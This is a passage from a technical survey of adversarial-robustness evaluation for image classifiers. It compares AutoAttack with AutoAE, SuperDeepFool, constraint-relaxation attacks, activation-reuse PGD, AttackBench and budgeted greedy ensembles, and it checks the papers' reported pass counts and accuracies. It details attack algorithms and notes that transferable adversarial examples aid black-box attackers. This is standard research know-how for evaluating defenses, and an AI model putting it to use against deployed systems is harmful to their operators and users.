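The median of the 29 improvements was 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000, and 22 were below 0.1. Gains this small rarely change which defense looks better. For most of the CIFAR models, AutoAE's main contribution is reaching AutoAttack's figure, or slightly below it, probably with less compute.

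The largest improvements are harder to interpret. On one ℓ2 defense, accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, while no other ℓ2 defense moved by more than 0.04 points. The paper doesn't explain why. The 0.46-point improvement is also far larger than the others for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the next largest being 0.09 points. RobustBench tests that defense at a radius of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, and does the same for the CIFAR-100 defense with the largest improvement. Liu, Peng and Tang say they matched each defense's radius, but the heading over their results gives 8/255. If they used 8/255 for these two defenses, the larger radius could explain some of the improvement.

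On ImageNet, all five models' accuracies differed by at least 0.18 points between AutoAttack and AutoAE, and two models swapped ranks. The two had 26.24% and 25.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 24.80% and 25.00% under AutoAE. Liu, Peng and Tang also ran AutoAE on all 50,000 ImageNet test images, and the order stayed reversed, at 24.42% and 24.68%.

AutoAE also produced adversarial examples that transfer better to other models. In six tests, Liu, Peng and Tang made examples on one CIFAR-10 defense and tested them on another. The second model's accuracy was 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points lower with AutoAE's examples than with AutoAttack's. This matters for an attacker who can't run the target model but can run a similar one.

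Liu, Peng and Tang also report a 20-point drop in robust accuracy that is more likely an evaluation error than a real break, because it comes from familiar attacks on a well-tested model. They built a separate ensemble for the top CIFAR-10 defense in their list and report that it cut robust accuracy to 46.3%, from 66.53% under their general ensemble. The new ensemble takes 664 steps, about as many as the general one, and Carlini–Wagner is its only attack that the general one lacks. A³ uses the Carlini–Wagner loss throughout, yet it beat AutoAttack by only 0.1 points on average across 47 models. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed the defense's best known accuracy as 66.56%. The leaderboard does record lower figures from outside attacks, including two from MALT on its CIFAR-100 list, but none from AutoAE, perhaps because nobody submitted them.

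### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems apply only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build its ensembles. They don't cover new images from the same dataset, although with a sample of 5,000 that should be a small problem. Streeter and Golovin show that the 63.2% bound weakens only gradually when each pick is slightly worse than the best available, so small errors in the measured gains do little harm. There is no similar guarantee for a different defense. The results on the 45 defenses are good evidence that the ensembles transfer, but almost all of those defenses were trained on attacked images, as the building models were.

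The chosen attacks could do much worse on other defenses, because the pool contains no gradient-free attack. Adding Square Attack to the pool would not have been enough. Its usual 5,000 queries exceed the cap of 1,000 steps, and on ordinary models it breaks very few images that the gradient attacks miss. Its gain per step is therefore tiny, and the greedy rule, which counts only the gains on one ordinary model, would leave it out. Yet on the k-winners-take-all defense, RobustBench lists 7.40% accuracy after one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for every model in case the gradient attacks fail.

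Building the ensemble on several defenses would help. Streeter and Golovin point out that an average of submodular tasks is submodular, so an evaluator can pool the images from many models, and the guarantee covers the average success rate over all of them. If one of the models has misleading gradients, an attack that works only on that model will now raise the average. Scionis and colleagues later built greedy ensembles on a set of training models, for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and tested them on held-out models. Averaging can still delay the attack that a rare kind of defense needs. If one model in 20 needs Square Attack, its images make up about 5% of the pool, and the greedy rule will choose the attack only after larger gains per step on the other 19 have run out.

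## 2023 to 2026: cheaper attacks and cheaper passes

A³ and AutoAE divide a budget among images or among attacks, but neither reduces the compute each pass takes. Faster attacks matter most for strong defenses. In about 2024, Pan, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the two models then at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one GPU (*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*). Since 2023, researchers have tried adding a fast attack, removing slow ones, letting the attack go outside the perturbation radius for a few steps, and skipping parts of the network.

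### A fast attack at the front

DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack that finished in under a minute in the timings from 2019, treats the model at each step as linear around the current image and jumps to where that linear model would change its answer. If *f* is the correct class's lead over a wrong class, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla f(x_i)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

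DeepFool usually succeeds in fewer than four steps, but the change it finds is larger than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, trace this to two faults. DeepFool overshoots the boundary between two classes, so an evaluator can typically shrink its change by about a tenth before the attack stops working. It also reaches the boundary at the wrong angle. The shortest path to the boundary under the ℓ2 distance meets it at a right angle, but on one large CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between DeepFool's change and the perpendicular was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect.

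SuperDeepFool adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the model misclassifies some point x̃, and computes *w*, the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score at that point. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary. The attack then keeps only the part of the change that runs along *w*:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model classifies the new point correctly, DeepFool starts again from there. The attack ends when a corrected point is still misclassified, usually within five or six rounds. The cosine on the same network rises to 0.80.

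On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, SuperDeepFool's median change was 0.80 after 49 gradient computations. FAB's was 0.81 after 900, and DeepFool's was 1.36 after 34. Against a robust MNIST model, an attack called ALMA found slightly smaller changes than SuperDeepFool (1.26 against 1.37), but it needed 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran SuperDeepFool, capped at 10 iterations, before AutoAttack's four attacks. All four still run on the images it fails to fool, so the evaluation is at least as strong as before, apart from random variation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the five attacks together ran up to twice as fast as the original four, with larger speedups at larger perturbation radii.

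The gain depends on the radius because a fast first attack saves passes only on images that break. *Less Is More?*, an ablation study of AutoAttack by Melis, Scionis and colleagues (one that removes parts to see what each contributes), reports an average of 8,112 passes per test point on a CIFAR-10 model with 82.8% robust accuracy under ℓ2. The surviving images took 9,727 passes each and account for about 8,054 of that average, so the other images add fewer than 60. SuperDeepFool took 46 gradients per image on a comparable defended model, or about 92 passes if each gradient needs one forward pass. Running it on the survivors too would add about 76 passes per test point, more than it could save. The doubling in speed must come from weak models or large radii, where most images break and evaluations already needed relatively few passes.

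### Replacing targeted Auto-PGD

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried replacing targeted Auto-PGD, which they call AutoAttack's computational bottleneck, with SuperDeepFool. They report that targeted Auto-PGD needs about 4,310 backward passes to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on every image and 5,660 for an adversarially trained one. These can't be per-image counts at AutoAttack's settings, where the nine targeted runs take at most 900 backward passes. Melis and colleagues' timings also suggest a different bottleneck. On the model with 82.8% robust accuracy, Square Attack, which a count of gradients leaves out, took half the running time, while FAB took 28% and targeted Auto-PGD 19%.

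The swap gave these results on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, under ℓ2 with a radius of 0.5:

| Model | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, with swap | Gradients, AutoAttack | Gradients, with swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| R2 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| R3 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| R4 | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| R5 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
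| R6 | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

On R3, the swap reduced the number of gradient computations by a factor of almost three. On R4, it missed 0.8 points of the images that AutoAttack broke, because it removed an attack instead of adding one.

Some of the other figures look doubtful. AutoAttack makes 1,900 backward passes on every image it fails to break, so R6's 67.6% robust accuracy implies an average of at least 1,284 per test point, but the table lists 721. R1, R4 and R5 are also below their minimum. The drops of about four points on R5 and R6 are also strange, because in the same comparison SuperDeepFool and targeted Auto-PGD differed on only a handful of the 1,000 images. The swap probably saves gradients, but the table is weak evidence of how many.

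### Which parts of AutoAttack do the work

If Square Attack and FAB take most of the time, the obvious economy is to drop them. Melis and colleagues built a version of AutoAttack with switches for each part and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of their models are adversarially trained: a large convolutional network (M1), a small one (M2) and a vision transformer (M3). The fourth, M4, relies on masked gradients. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ as each attack joins the sequence, with the running cost on M1:

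| Attacks so far | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Passes per point (M1) | Seconds (M1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% | 196 | 74 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% | 1,440 | 556 |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% | 3,290 | 1,258 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% | 6,683 | 2,449 |

On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together broke one image out of 3,000, though they used 78% of M1's passes. Under ℓ2 they broke none. This agrees with Croce and Hein's result on their strongest CIFAR-10 model.

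On M4, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. An evaluator who had dropped it based on the other three columns would have reported a robust accuracy nearly twice as high. FAB broke nothing on M4 either, so the case for dropping it is stronger than for Square Attack. But M4 is a single model, and FAB's results could differ on other kinds of masking.

Melis and colleagues also switched off two smaller mechanisms. The random starting point usually changed the final accuracy by 0.1 points or less, and not always in the attacker's favor. On M4 it helped the first Auto-PGD run by 1.3 points, but the difference had gone by the end of the sequence. Expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over several random versions of the input or model, also made almost no difference. But switching it on added only about one pass per run, far from the 20 gradients per step that Croce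 and Hein average for randomized defenses, and a deterministic model has no noise to average out. The result is therefore not a reason to stop averaging when evaluating randomized defenses.

### Stepping outside the radius

Pan and colleagues replace the whole ensemble with one attack that may temporarily exceed the radius. Their constraint relaxation attack first makes a PGD run and ranks the wrong classes by the probability that the model gives them on the resulting image. It then makes targeted runs towards the top few, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the class count. Each run takes 150 steps in five blocks of 30. The step size α is half the radius in the first block and halves in each later one. Within a block, the limit on the change is

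$$\varepsilon' = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \alpha & \text{for steps 1 to 10} \\ \varepsilon - \alpha & \text{for step 21} \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At a radius of 8/255, the first block starts with ten steps in which pixels may change by up to 12/255. The limit then drops to 8/255, falls to 4/255 for a single step and returns to 8/255. The second block uses 10/255 and 6/255 in place of 12/255 and 4/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true radius and checks whether the model misclassifies it, so every reported success is a valid adversarial example. Exceeding the radius is meant to free runs that get stuck at a poor local maximum within it.

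The attack uses up to five restarts. From the second one on, it drops images whose loss shows they are still far from being misclassified, much as A³ does.

On 105 RobustBench models, all under ℓ∞, the attack used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, usually by around a tenth of a percentage point. On the one model where Pan and colleagues checked, the gain wasn't just luck. The new attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more. When they reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds, ten never broke, and the other eight broke in 5% to 47% of the runs.

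How much of this comes from the relaxation? Pan and colleagues ran their attack without it, leaving everything else the same. The three most robust CIFAR-10 models came out like this:

| Model | AutoAttack | New attack without relaxation | With relaxation | Passes, AutoAttack | Passes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.71% | 73.71% | 73.59% | 7,241 | 173 |
| Second | 72.08% | 72.12% | 71.85% | 7,073 | 166 |
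| Third | 71.59% | 71.61% | 71.42% | 7,040 | 171 |

Without relaxation, the attack matches AutoAttack to within four images in 10,000. Relaxation gains another 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't explain the attack's speed. Adding relaxation to AutoAttack's own Auto-PGD lowered accuracy on two models by only 0.03 and 0.05 points.

Much of the speedup comes from leaving attacks out. On one of the two models in that last test, AutoAttack used 6,666 passes per test point and left 67.73% robust accuracy. Targeted Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, used 1,291 passes on its own and left 67.78%. The new attack used 166 and left 67.55%. Dropping the other three attacks cuts the number of passes by a factor of about five, and the new attack's design cuts it by a further factor of about eight.

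That factor of eight is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. An image that survives the attack should go through at least one full 150-step run, so the first model in the table, where 73.59% of images survive, should need at least 110 backward passes per test point on average. The reported average is 65. Either the code stops attacking hard images sooner than the description implies, or it counts passes differently. Evaluators should count the passes independently before relying on the 38-fold figure.

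It is unclear whether the attack works against masked gradients. It has no gradient-free component, and its rule for abandoning images relies on the loss of a gradient attack. Pan and colleagues list results for 50 of the 105 models, mostly the more robust ones in each dataset. The attack failed to beat AutoAttack on ten of the 105. It lost by 0.06 points or less on the three that are listed, but results for the other seven are not given. A defense whose gradient masking AutoAttack overcomes would rank low on robust accuracy, so any serious weakness against masking would show up among the unlisted models.

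### Recomputing less of the network

All of these methods reduce the number of passes. Hou and colleagues try to reduce the computation in each pass. Each layer of a network turns an array of numbers, its input activations, into the next layer's input. An attack changes the image only slightly at each step, especially late in a run, so most layers receive nearly the same input as they did one step earlier. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (a small standard network), the inputs changed by only 0.3% to 0.8% at the fifth step, depending on the layer, compared with 0.7% to 9.5% on a normally trained one. The smaller changes help evaluators, who run most of their passes on robust models.

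Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares each layer's input *a* at step *t* with its input at the previous step. It reuses the layer's old output if

$$\frac{\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert a_t\rVert} < \rho$$

and recomputes the layer otherwise. A higher threshold ρ saves more and weakens the attack.

Reusing a layer's stored output causes a problem in the backward pass. The output was computed in the previous step, so it has no link to the current image in the computation graph, and the gradient through that layer is zero. Hou and colleagues fix this by taking the gradient at the stored output and running it backward through the layer as if the layer had just computed that output. Without this fix, the attack is much weaker, especially when the compute budget is small.

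They prove that the best possible layer-by-layer schedule is at least as strong as the best early stop with the same amount of compute, because stopping early is itself a schedule that computes every layer up to some step and none after it. But 18 layers and 20 steps allow 2³⁶⁰ schedules, too many to try them all. The threshold is a shortcut for choosing a schedule, and the proof doesn't cover it.

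In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy further than PGD and two of its variants at every compute budget tested, and its lead was largest at the smallest budgets. Budgets were measured relative to the compute needed for 20 ordinary PGD steps. The 2026 conference version adds AutoAttack, which did worse than all the other attacks with the same compute, but the comparison is unfair because AutoAttack's first attack alone takes 100 steps.

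#### What the cost figure leaves out

Hou and colleagues define cost as the share of layer operations that the attack carries out in full. But a reused layer still needs its backward computation, because the repair requires it and gradients change too much between steps to be reused as activations are. On the robust network, gradients changed by about 10% to 20% per step in most layers, and on the normal one by 50% or more in the later layers. If a forward and a backward pass take equal time and the attack recomputes 30% of the layers, it takes about (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 65% as long as ordinary PGD, a saving of 35% rather than the 70% their definition implies.

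The 30% figure comes from adversarial training, where the defender runs an attack on every training image and so pays for attacks throughout. Hou and colleagues claim comparable performance with 30% of the original computation. They start with a high threshold, which makes early attacks weak and cheap, and lower it to zero over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). A parameter λ controls how fast it falls. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

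| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 80.18% | 48.75% | 100% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 1 | 85.25% | 43.66% | 28% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 2 | 82.33% | 47.45% | 44% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 3 | 81.09% | 48.88% | 56% |
| Constant threshold, 0.025 | 80.52% | 48.78% | 45% |
| Constant threshold, 0.03 | 81.38% | 45.37% | 32% |

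Near 30% of the computation, robust accuracy drops by 3.4 to 5.1 points. The results are "comparable" only if clean and robust accuracy are added together, since the model at 28% gains about as much on unaltered images as it loses under attack. Hou and colleagues also write that λ = 2 uses under 30% of the computation, but their appendix gives 44%. The table supports a figure of about 45% with no loss of robustness, which is roughly 70% of the actual work by the calculation above.

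The results are also sensitive to the constant threshold. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.035 increased the share of operations from 32% to 52% and lowered robust accuracy to 41.15%. Activations change more in less robust networks, so a model trained on weak attacks may need more recomputation, which would reduce the saving.

### Combining the savings

Some of these savings overlap. SuperDeepFool saves passes on images that break, while dropping FAB and Square Attack saves them on images that don't. After dropping them, the two Auto-PGD attacks use 1,709 passes per test point on the model with 82.8% robust accuracy. About 1,656 of those are spent on images that survive, so a faster first attack could save at most about 53. Constraint relaxation already includes the savings from dropping the other attacks and also abandons survivors, so adding A³'s rule would probably gain little.

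Activation reuse is the only one of these methods whose savings could multiply with those of the others, because it reduces the compute within each pass. Nobody has tried combining them. Reuse may save less with constraint relaxation, whose early steps are half the radius and so change the activations a lot. It should help most with attacks that make no backward passes, because the saving on forward passes applies to all their passes. In the conference version of their paper, Hou and colleagues suggest extending it to attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Square Attack makes half of AutoAttack's passes, so it would offer the largest saving, but reuse is also risky there. Late in a run, Square Attack changes small squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. If a change alters the activations by less than the reuse threshold, the model returns the old score and the attack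 discards a change that might have worked.

Of these methods, only the cut-down AutoAttack was tested on a defense identified as masking its gradients, and it failed on that model. SuperDeepFool's AutoAttack variants were tested on adversarially trained models and an ordinary one, and activation reuse was tested on standard networks with and without adversarial training. Putting SuperDeepFool first is still safe because AutoAttack runs after it, but the other methods need a check.

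Running Square Attack on a random sample of the survivors is a check that takes few passes. On a model like the one that took 166 passes per point, constraint relaxation needs about 1.7 million passes for 10,000 images, and Square Attack on 300 survivors adds at most 1.5 million. The total is about a twentieth of AutoAttack's 66.7 million. If none of the 300 breaks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that one run of Square Attack would break no more than about 1% of the survivors, or 0.7 points of accuracy. If any breaks, the evaluator has to run Square Attack on every survivor. On a model with 67.55% robust accuracy, that takes about 34 million passes and brings the total to about half of AutoAttack's. On M4, Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 images that the Auto-PGD attacks had left, so even a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included one that it broke.

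## 2025 to 2026: counting passes and choosing a budget in advance

The speedups in the last section rely on each team's own pass counts, some of which don't fit the algorithms they describe. Two later projects count passes outside the attack. Cinà and colleagues published AttackBench, the benchmark with the 2,000-pass cap, at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Scionis and colleagues released *Adversarial Frontiers* in July 2026. It uses the same count to build ensembles for a budget that the evaluator chooses in advance.

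### Stopping every attack at 2,000 passes

AttackBench counts passes with a wrapper around the model, so the attack's code doesn't have to change. Each forward or backward pass on an image adds one to that image's count. Once the count reaches 2,000, the wrapper returns the correct label on every forward pass and a zero gradient on every backward pass. The attack then runs to its last step without crashing, but it can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change for each image, because some libraries return the image from the last step even if an earlier one was better.

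For a fixed-radius attack, AttackBench searches for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. It runs the attack ten times per image and divides the 2,000 passes among the runs, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each. Under ℓ∞, the first run uses a radius of 1/255. The radius doubles after each failure (or halves after each success) until one radius has failed and another has succeeded. Each remaining run then tests the midpoint between the largest radius that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For an image that breaks only at 10/255 or more, the attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), succeeds at 16, 12 and 10, and fails at 9, 9.5 and 9.75, so the search reports 10/255.

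The cap disadvantages attacks designed for longer runs. Most versions of Carlini–Wagner take 10,000 steps by default, so Cinà and colleagues shortened their runs to fit. They otherwise kept each implementation's default settings.

### Scoring an attack on every radius at once

A robustness curve plots a model's robust accuracy under an attack, ρ(ε), against the radius ε. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. To get the best curve available, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call this curve the attack frontier. If ε₀ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, the area under attack *a*'s curve and its optimality score are

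$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{score}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images. The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area left by an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, or 100%. AttackBench averages the scores over several models.

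Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and two attacks break them at these distances, in 255ths:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 9 | 12 | 79% |
| Attack B | 8 | 6 | 14 | 71% |
| Frontier | 4 | 6 | 12 | 100% |

The area under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. With ε₀ = 12, the area is 25/3 for A, 26/3 for B and 22/3 for the frontier.

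The score depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If both attacks had needed a distance of 60 on image 3, A would score 97% and B 96%, even though their results on the other two images would be unchanged. Attacks with real differences can therefore all score close to 100%, and a gap of half a point may matter.

### The same attack, the same passes, a different result

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' code. They report 815 experiments, although the runs they list add up to 650. They ran the attacks on five models using the full CIFAR-10 test set and on four models using 5,000 ImageNet images.

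Two implementations of the same attack can use the same number of passes and differ enormously in strength. These are five libraries' versions of PGD under ℓ2, all attacking one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model:

| Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds | Images broken at any distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchAttacks | 1,000 | 990 | 812 | 100% | 94.9 |
| ART | 1,010 | 980 | 765 | 99.9% | 93.3 |
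| Foolbox | 1,000 | 990 | 729 | 100% | 86.4 |
| DeepRobust | 1,005 | 657 | 262 | 9.5% | 67.6 |
| AdvLib | 999 | 989 | 274 | 100% | 29.4 |

AdvLib's version runs about three times as fast as TorchAttacks' but scores less than a third as high. Each version ran with its default settings, so a poorly chosen default step size could explain a gap like this. However, the library alone is not a reliable guide to an attack's strength, because AdvLib's PGD is among the five best attacks under ℓ∞.

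In some cases Cinà and colleagues found the cause. On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scores 97.0 under ℓ∞ and 95.9 under ℓ2, while the original code scores 39.1 and 36.2. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The two versions score about the same on CIFAR-10, so a check on that dataset alone would not have revealed the problem. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two class scores in separate backward passes when a single pass would be enough, so they get fewer steps under the same cap. Other versions crash, for example when an image's label has an unexpected number.

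The low scores are less trustworthy than the high ones. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on an undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2. The model then misclassified 5.2% of the images, which is about its ordinary error rate. An attack that does nothing should score zero under the formula, but the published score is 66.2. DeepRobust's 67.6 in the table has the same problem, since an attack that breaks so few images can't come near the frontier.

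Because of these gaps, a weak implementation can make a defense look too robust, or make a new attack compared with it look like a bigger advance than it is. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. An equal cap on passes allows a fair comparison of implementations, but it shows which algorithm is better only if the implementations are good.

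No attack reached 100% under any norm. On CIFAR-10 the best averages were 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. For every attack, other attacks broke some images at a smaller distance, which is the reason to use an ensemble.

### Dividing passes in advance

Scionis and colleagues start from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work for every distance. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that finds the smallest change in a single run. They wrote it because Auto-PGD did very well in AttackBench even though it had to restart at ten radii. The new version estimates the distance to the boundary from the first gradient and uses that as its starting radius. Whenever the attack succeeds, the radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful change so far, and otherwise it grows. The attack has the two usual losses, cross-entropy and DLR.

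Each attack in the pool has one ordinary run and nine targeted runs, and most also have five restarts. Scionis and colleagues ran each of these for 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, on 1,000 images per model and recorded the smallest distance found so far after every ten passes. As with AutoAE, building an ensemble from these records takes no further passes.

An ensemble is a list *q* of pass counts, one for each run in the pool. Most of the counts are zero. At each round, the greedy rule considers raising one run *a* from its current count to any higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000. If *S* is the average optimality score over the training models, *q′* is the list after the change and q̂ is the new count for run *a*, the gain per added pass is

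$$g = \frac{S(q') - S(q)}{\hat{q} - q_a}$$

The rule makes the change with the highest *g* and repeats until no change within the budget helps. When it extends a run, it counts only the added passes, whereas AutoAE counted the full length of the new run. A restart can have passes only if the ordinary run of that attack has some, and a targeted run can't have more passes than the run towards the next likelier class.

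Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. This is the allocation for ℓ∞:

| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN (another attack that adjusts its radius as it runs) | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD (adjusts how much weight a small change gets) | – | – | 800 |
| PDPGD, restarts | – | – | 2,700 |
| New Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 700 | 700 | 700 |
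| New Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, restarts | 100 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| New Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, targeted | – | – | 100 |
| New Auto-PGD, DLR | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| New Auto-PGD, DLR, restarts | 1,700 | 3,500 | 3,600 |

Restarts take 8,700 of the 12,000 passes and targeted runs take 100. The standard version of AutoAttack uses no restarts and spends nearly half its passes on targeted runs. The greedy rule may favor restarts because the score covers all radii, many of them much smaller or larger than the standard one.

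Each tier contains the one below it, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 passes and continue later without repeating any work. The drawback is that short runs are the opening part of long ones. An allocation of 700 passes covers the first 350 steps of a run whose step size shrinks on a schedule set for 500 steps. A run planned for 350 steps might do better with the same passes, but the evaluator could not extend it later.

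### Why the greedy rule works here too

Scionis and colleagues describe their rule as a heuristic and prove nothing about it, but the score has the same property that gave AutoAE its guarantee. The derivation below is original to this reference.

Let *d* with the subscript *a* be the smallest distance that run *a* finds for an image *x*, and define the run's value on that image as

$$v_a(x) = \max\{0,\ \varepsilon_0 - d_a(x)\}$$

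Each correctly classified image adds to the area until the radius reaches its distance, or until ε₀ if the distance is greater. The numerator of the score is therefore the sum of the values over the correctly classified images, divided by the number of test images. An ensemble keeps the smallest distance that any of its runs finds, so its value on an image is the largest value among its runs. The score of an ensemble *E* becomes

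$$\mathrm{score}(E) = \frac{\sum_x \max_{a\in E} v_a(x)}{\sum_x \max_{a\in \text{pool}} v_a(x)}$$

If run *b*'s value on image *x* exceeds the best value in *E*, adding *b* to *E* raises the numerator by the difference. Otherwise, the numerator on that image doesn't change. If a larger ensemble *F* contains every run in *E*, its best value on the image is at least as high, so *b* adds no more to *F* than to *E*. The same inequality holds after summing over images, dividing by the fixed denominator and averaging over models. The score is therefore submodular, and it is monotone because another run cannot lower a maximum. In the three-image case, B scores 71% alone but adds only 21 points to A. AutoAE's success rate is the special case in which every value is 0 or 1.

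The 63.2% bound from the 2022 section mostly carries over. The proof relies on the fact that raising every run to its count in the best ensemble for a budget of *Q* passes would take at most *Q* added passes. Counting only added passes against the budget helps, since each change then uses less of it.

The argument doesn't hold under the ordering rules, however. If the best change is a long run towards the fourth most likely class, the greedy rule can't make it until three other runs have as many passes. The bound therefore applies to a version without those rules and, as with AutoAE, only at totals where a pick ends. It also doesn't cover models outside the training set.

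The measured scores give a much tighter limit. The 12,000-pass ensembles averaged 98.9% under ℓ1 and 99.6% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on models not used to build them. No ensemble from this pool can score above 100%, so even a perfect division of the passes could add at most about 1.1 points under ℓ1 and 0.4 under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on those models.

### Two comparisons with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The two groups' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points at every tier. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code release as one of the 17, and 12 are adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes.

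#### Whole curves

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one radius and no distances. To get a curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii on each model and joined the results with straight lines. The averages below, worked out from their results for each held-out model, are optimality scores:

| Distance | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Models (of 13) where 12,000 passes match or beat AutoAttack |
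|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 10 |

The ensembles did this with fewer passes. Nine of the ten radii are percentiles of the frontier's distances. If they are evenly spaced, about half the images survive on average, and the AutoAttack formula from the 2020 section gives roughly 4,900 passes per point at each radius. The whole curve would take more than 40,000 passes per point, over three times the top tier.

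The straight lines between radii may lower AutoAttack's score. Where the true curve dips below a line, the area comes out too large and the score falls. This could account for part of the average gap under ℓ∞, which is only 0.3 points, but it is less likely to matter under ℓ2, where the gap is 2.4 points.

#### The standard radius

At the single radius that leaderboards use, the picture is different. These are the numbers of held-out models on which each tier matches or beats AutoAttack's robust accuracy:

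| Distance | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Average change in robust accuracy, 12,000 passes | AutoAttack's average passes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 0.6 points lower | 1,565 |
| ℓ2 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1.5 points lower | 4,322 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 points higher | 5,062 |

A stronger attack leaves lower robust accuracy. Under ℓ∞, four of the five successes are ties, including one on a model with zero robust accuracy, so the 12,000-pass ensemble beat AutoAttack on one model out of 13. It used more than twice as many passes as AutoAttack. Where it lost, it left robust accuracy 0.1 to 0.9 points higher, a difference of one to nine images in 1,000.

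The ensemble's gains under ℓ2 were all on models trained against ℓ∞ changes, not ℓ2 changes. Only four of the 30 models were trained specifically against ℓ2 changes, and all four were in the training group. On three of them the 12,000-pass ensemble tied with AutoAttack, and on the fourth it was 0.1 points worse. For defenses tested under the distance they were trained against, AutoAttack's figures seem to be about as low as these attacks can get them.

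Moving from the 4,000-pass tier to the 12,000-pass tier lowered robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius by at most 0.3 points on any CIFAR-10 model and 0.6 points on any ImageNet model. Under ℓ1, it lowered accuracy by up to 3.2 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore use the extra passes for ℓ1 rather than ℓ∞.

### What a broken point costs

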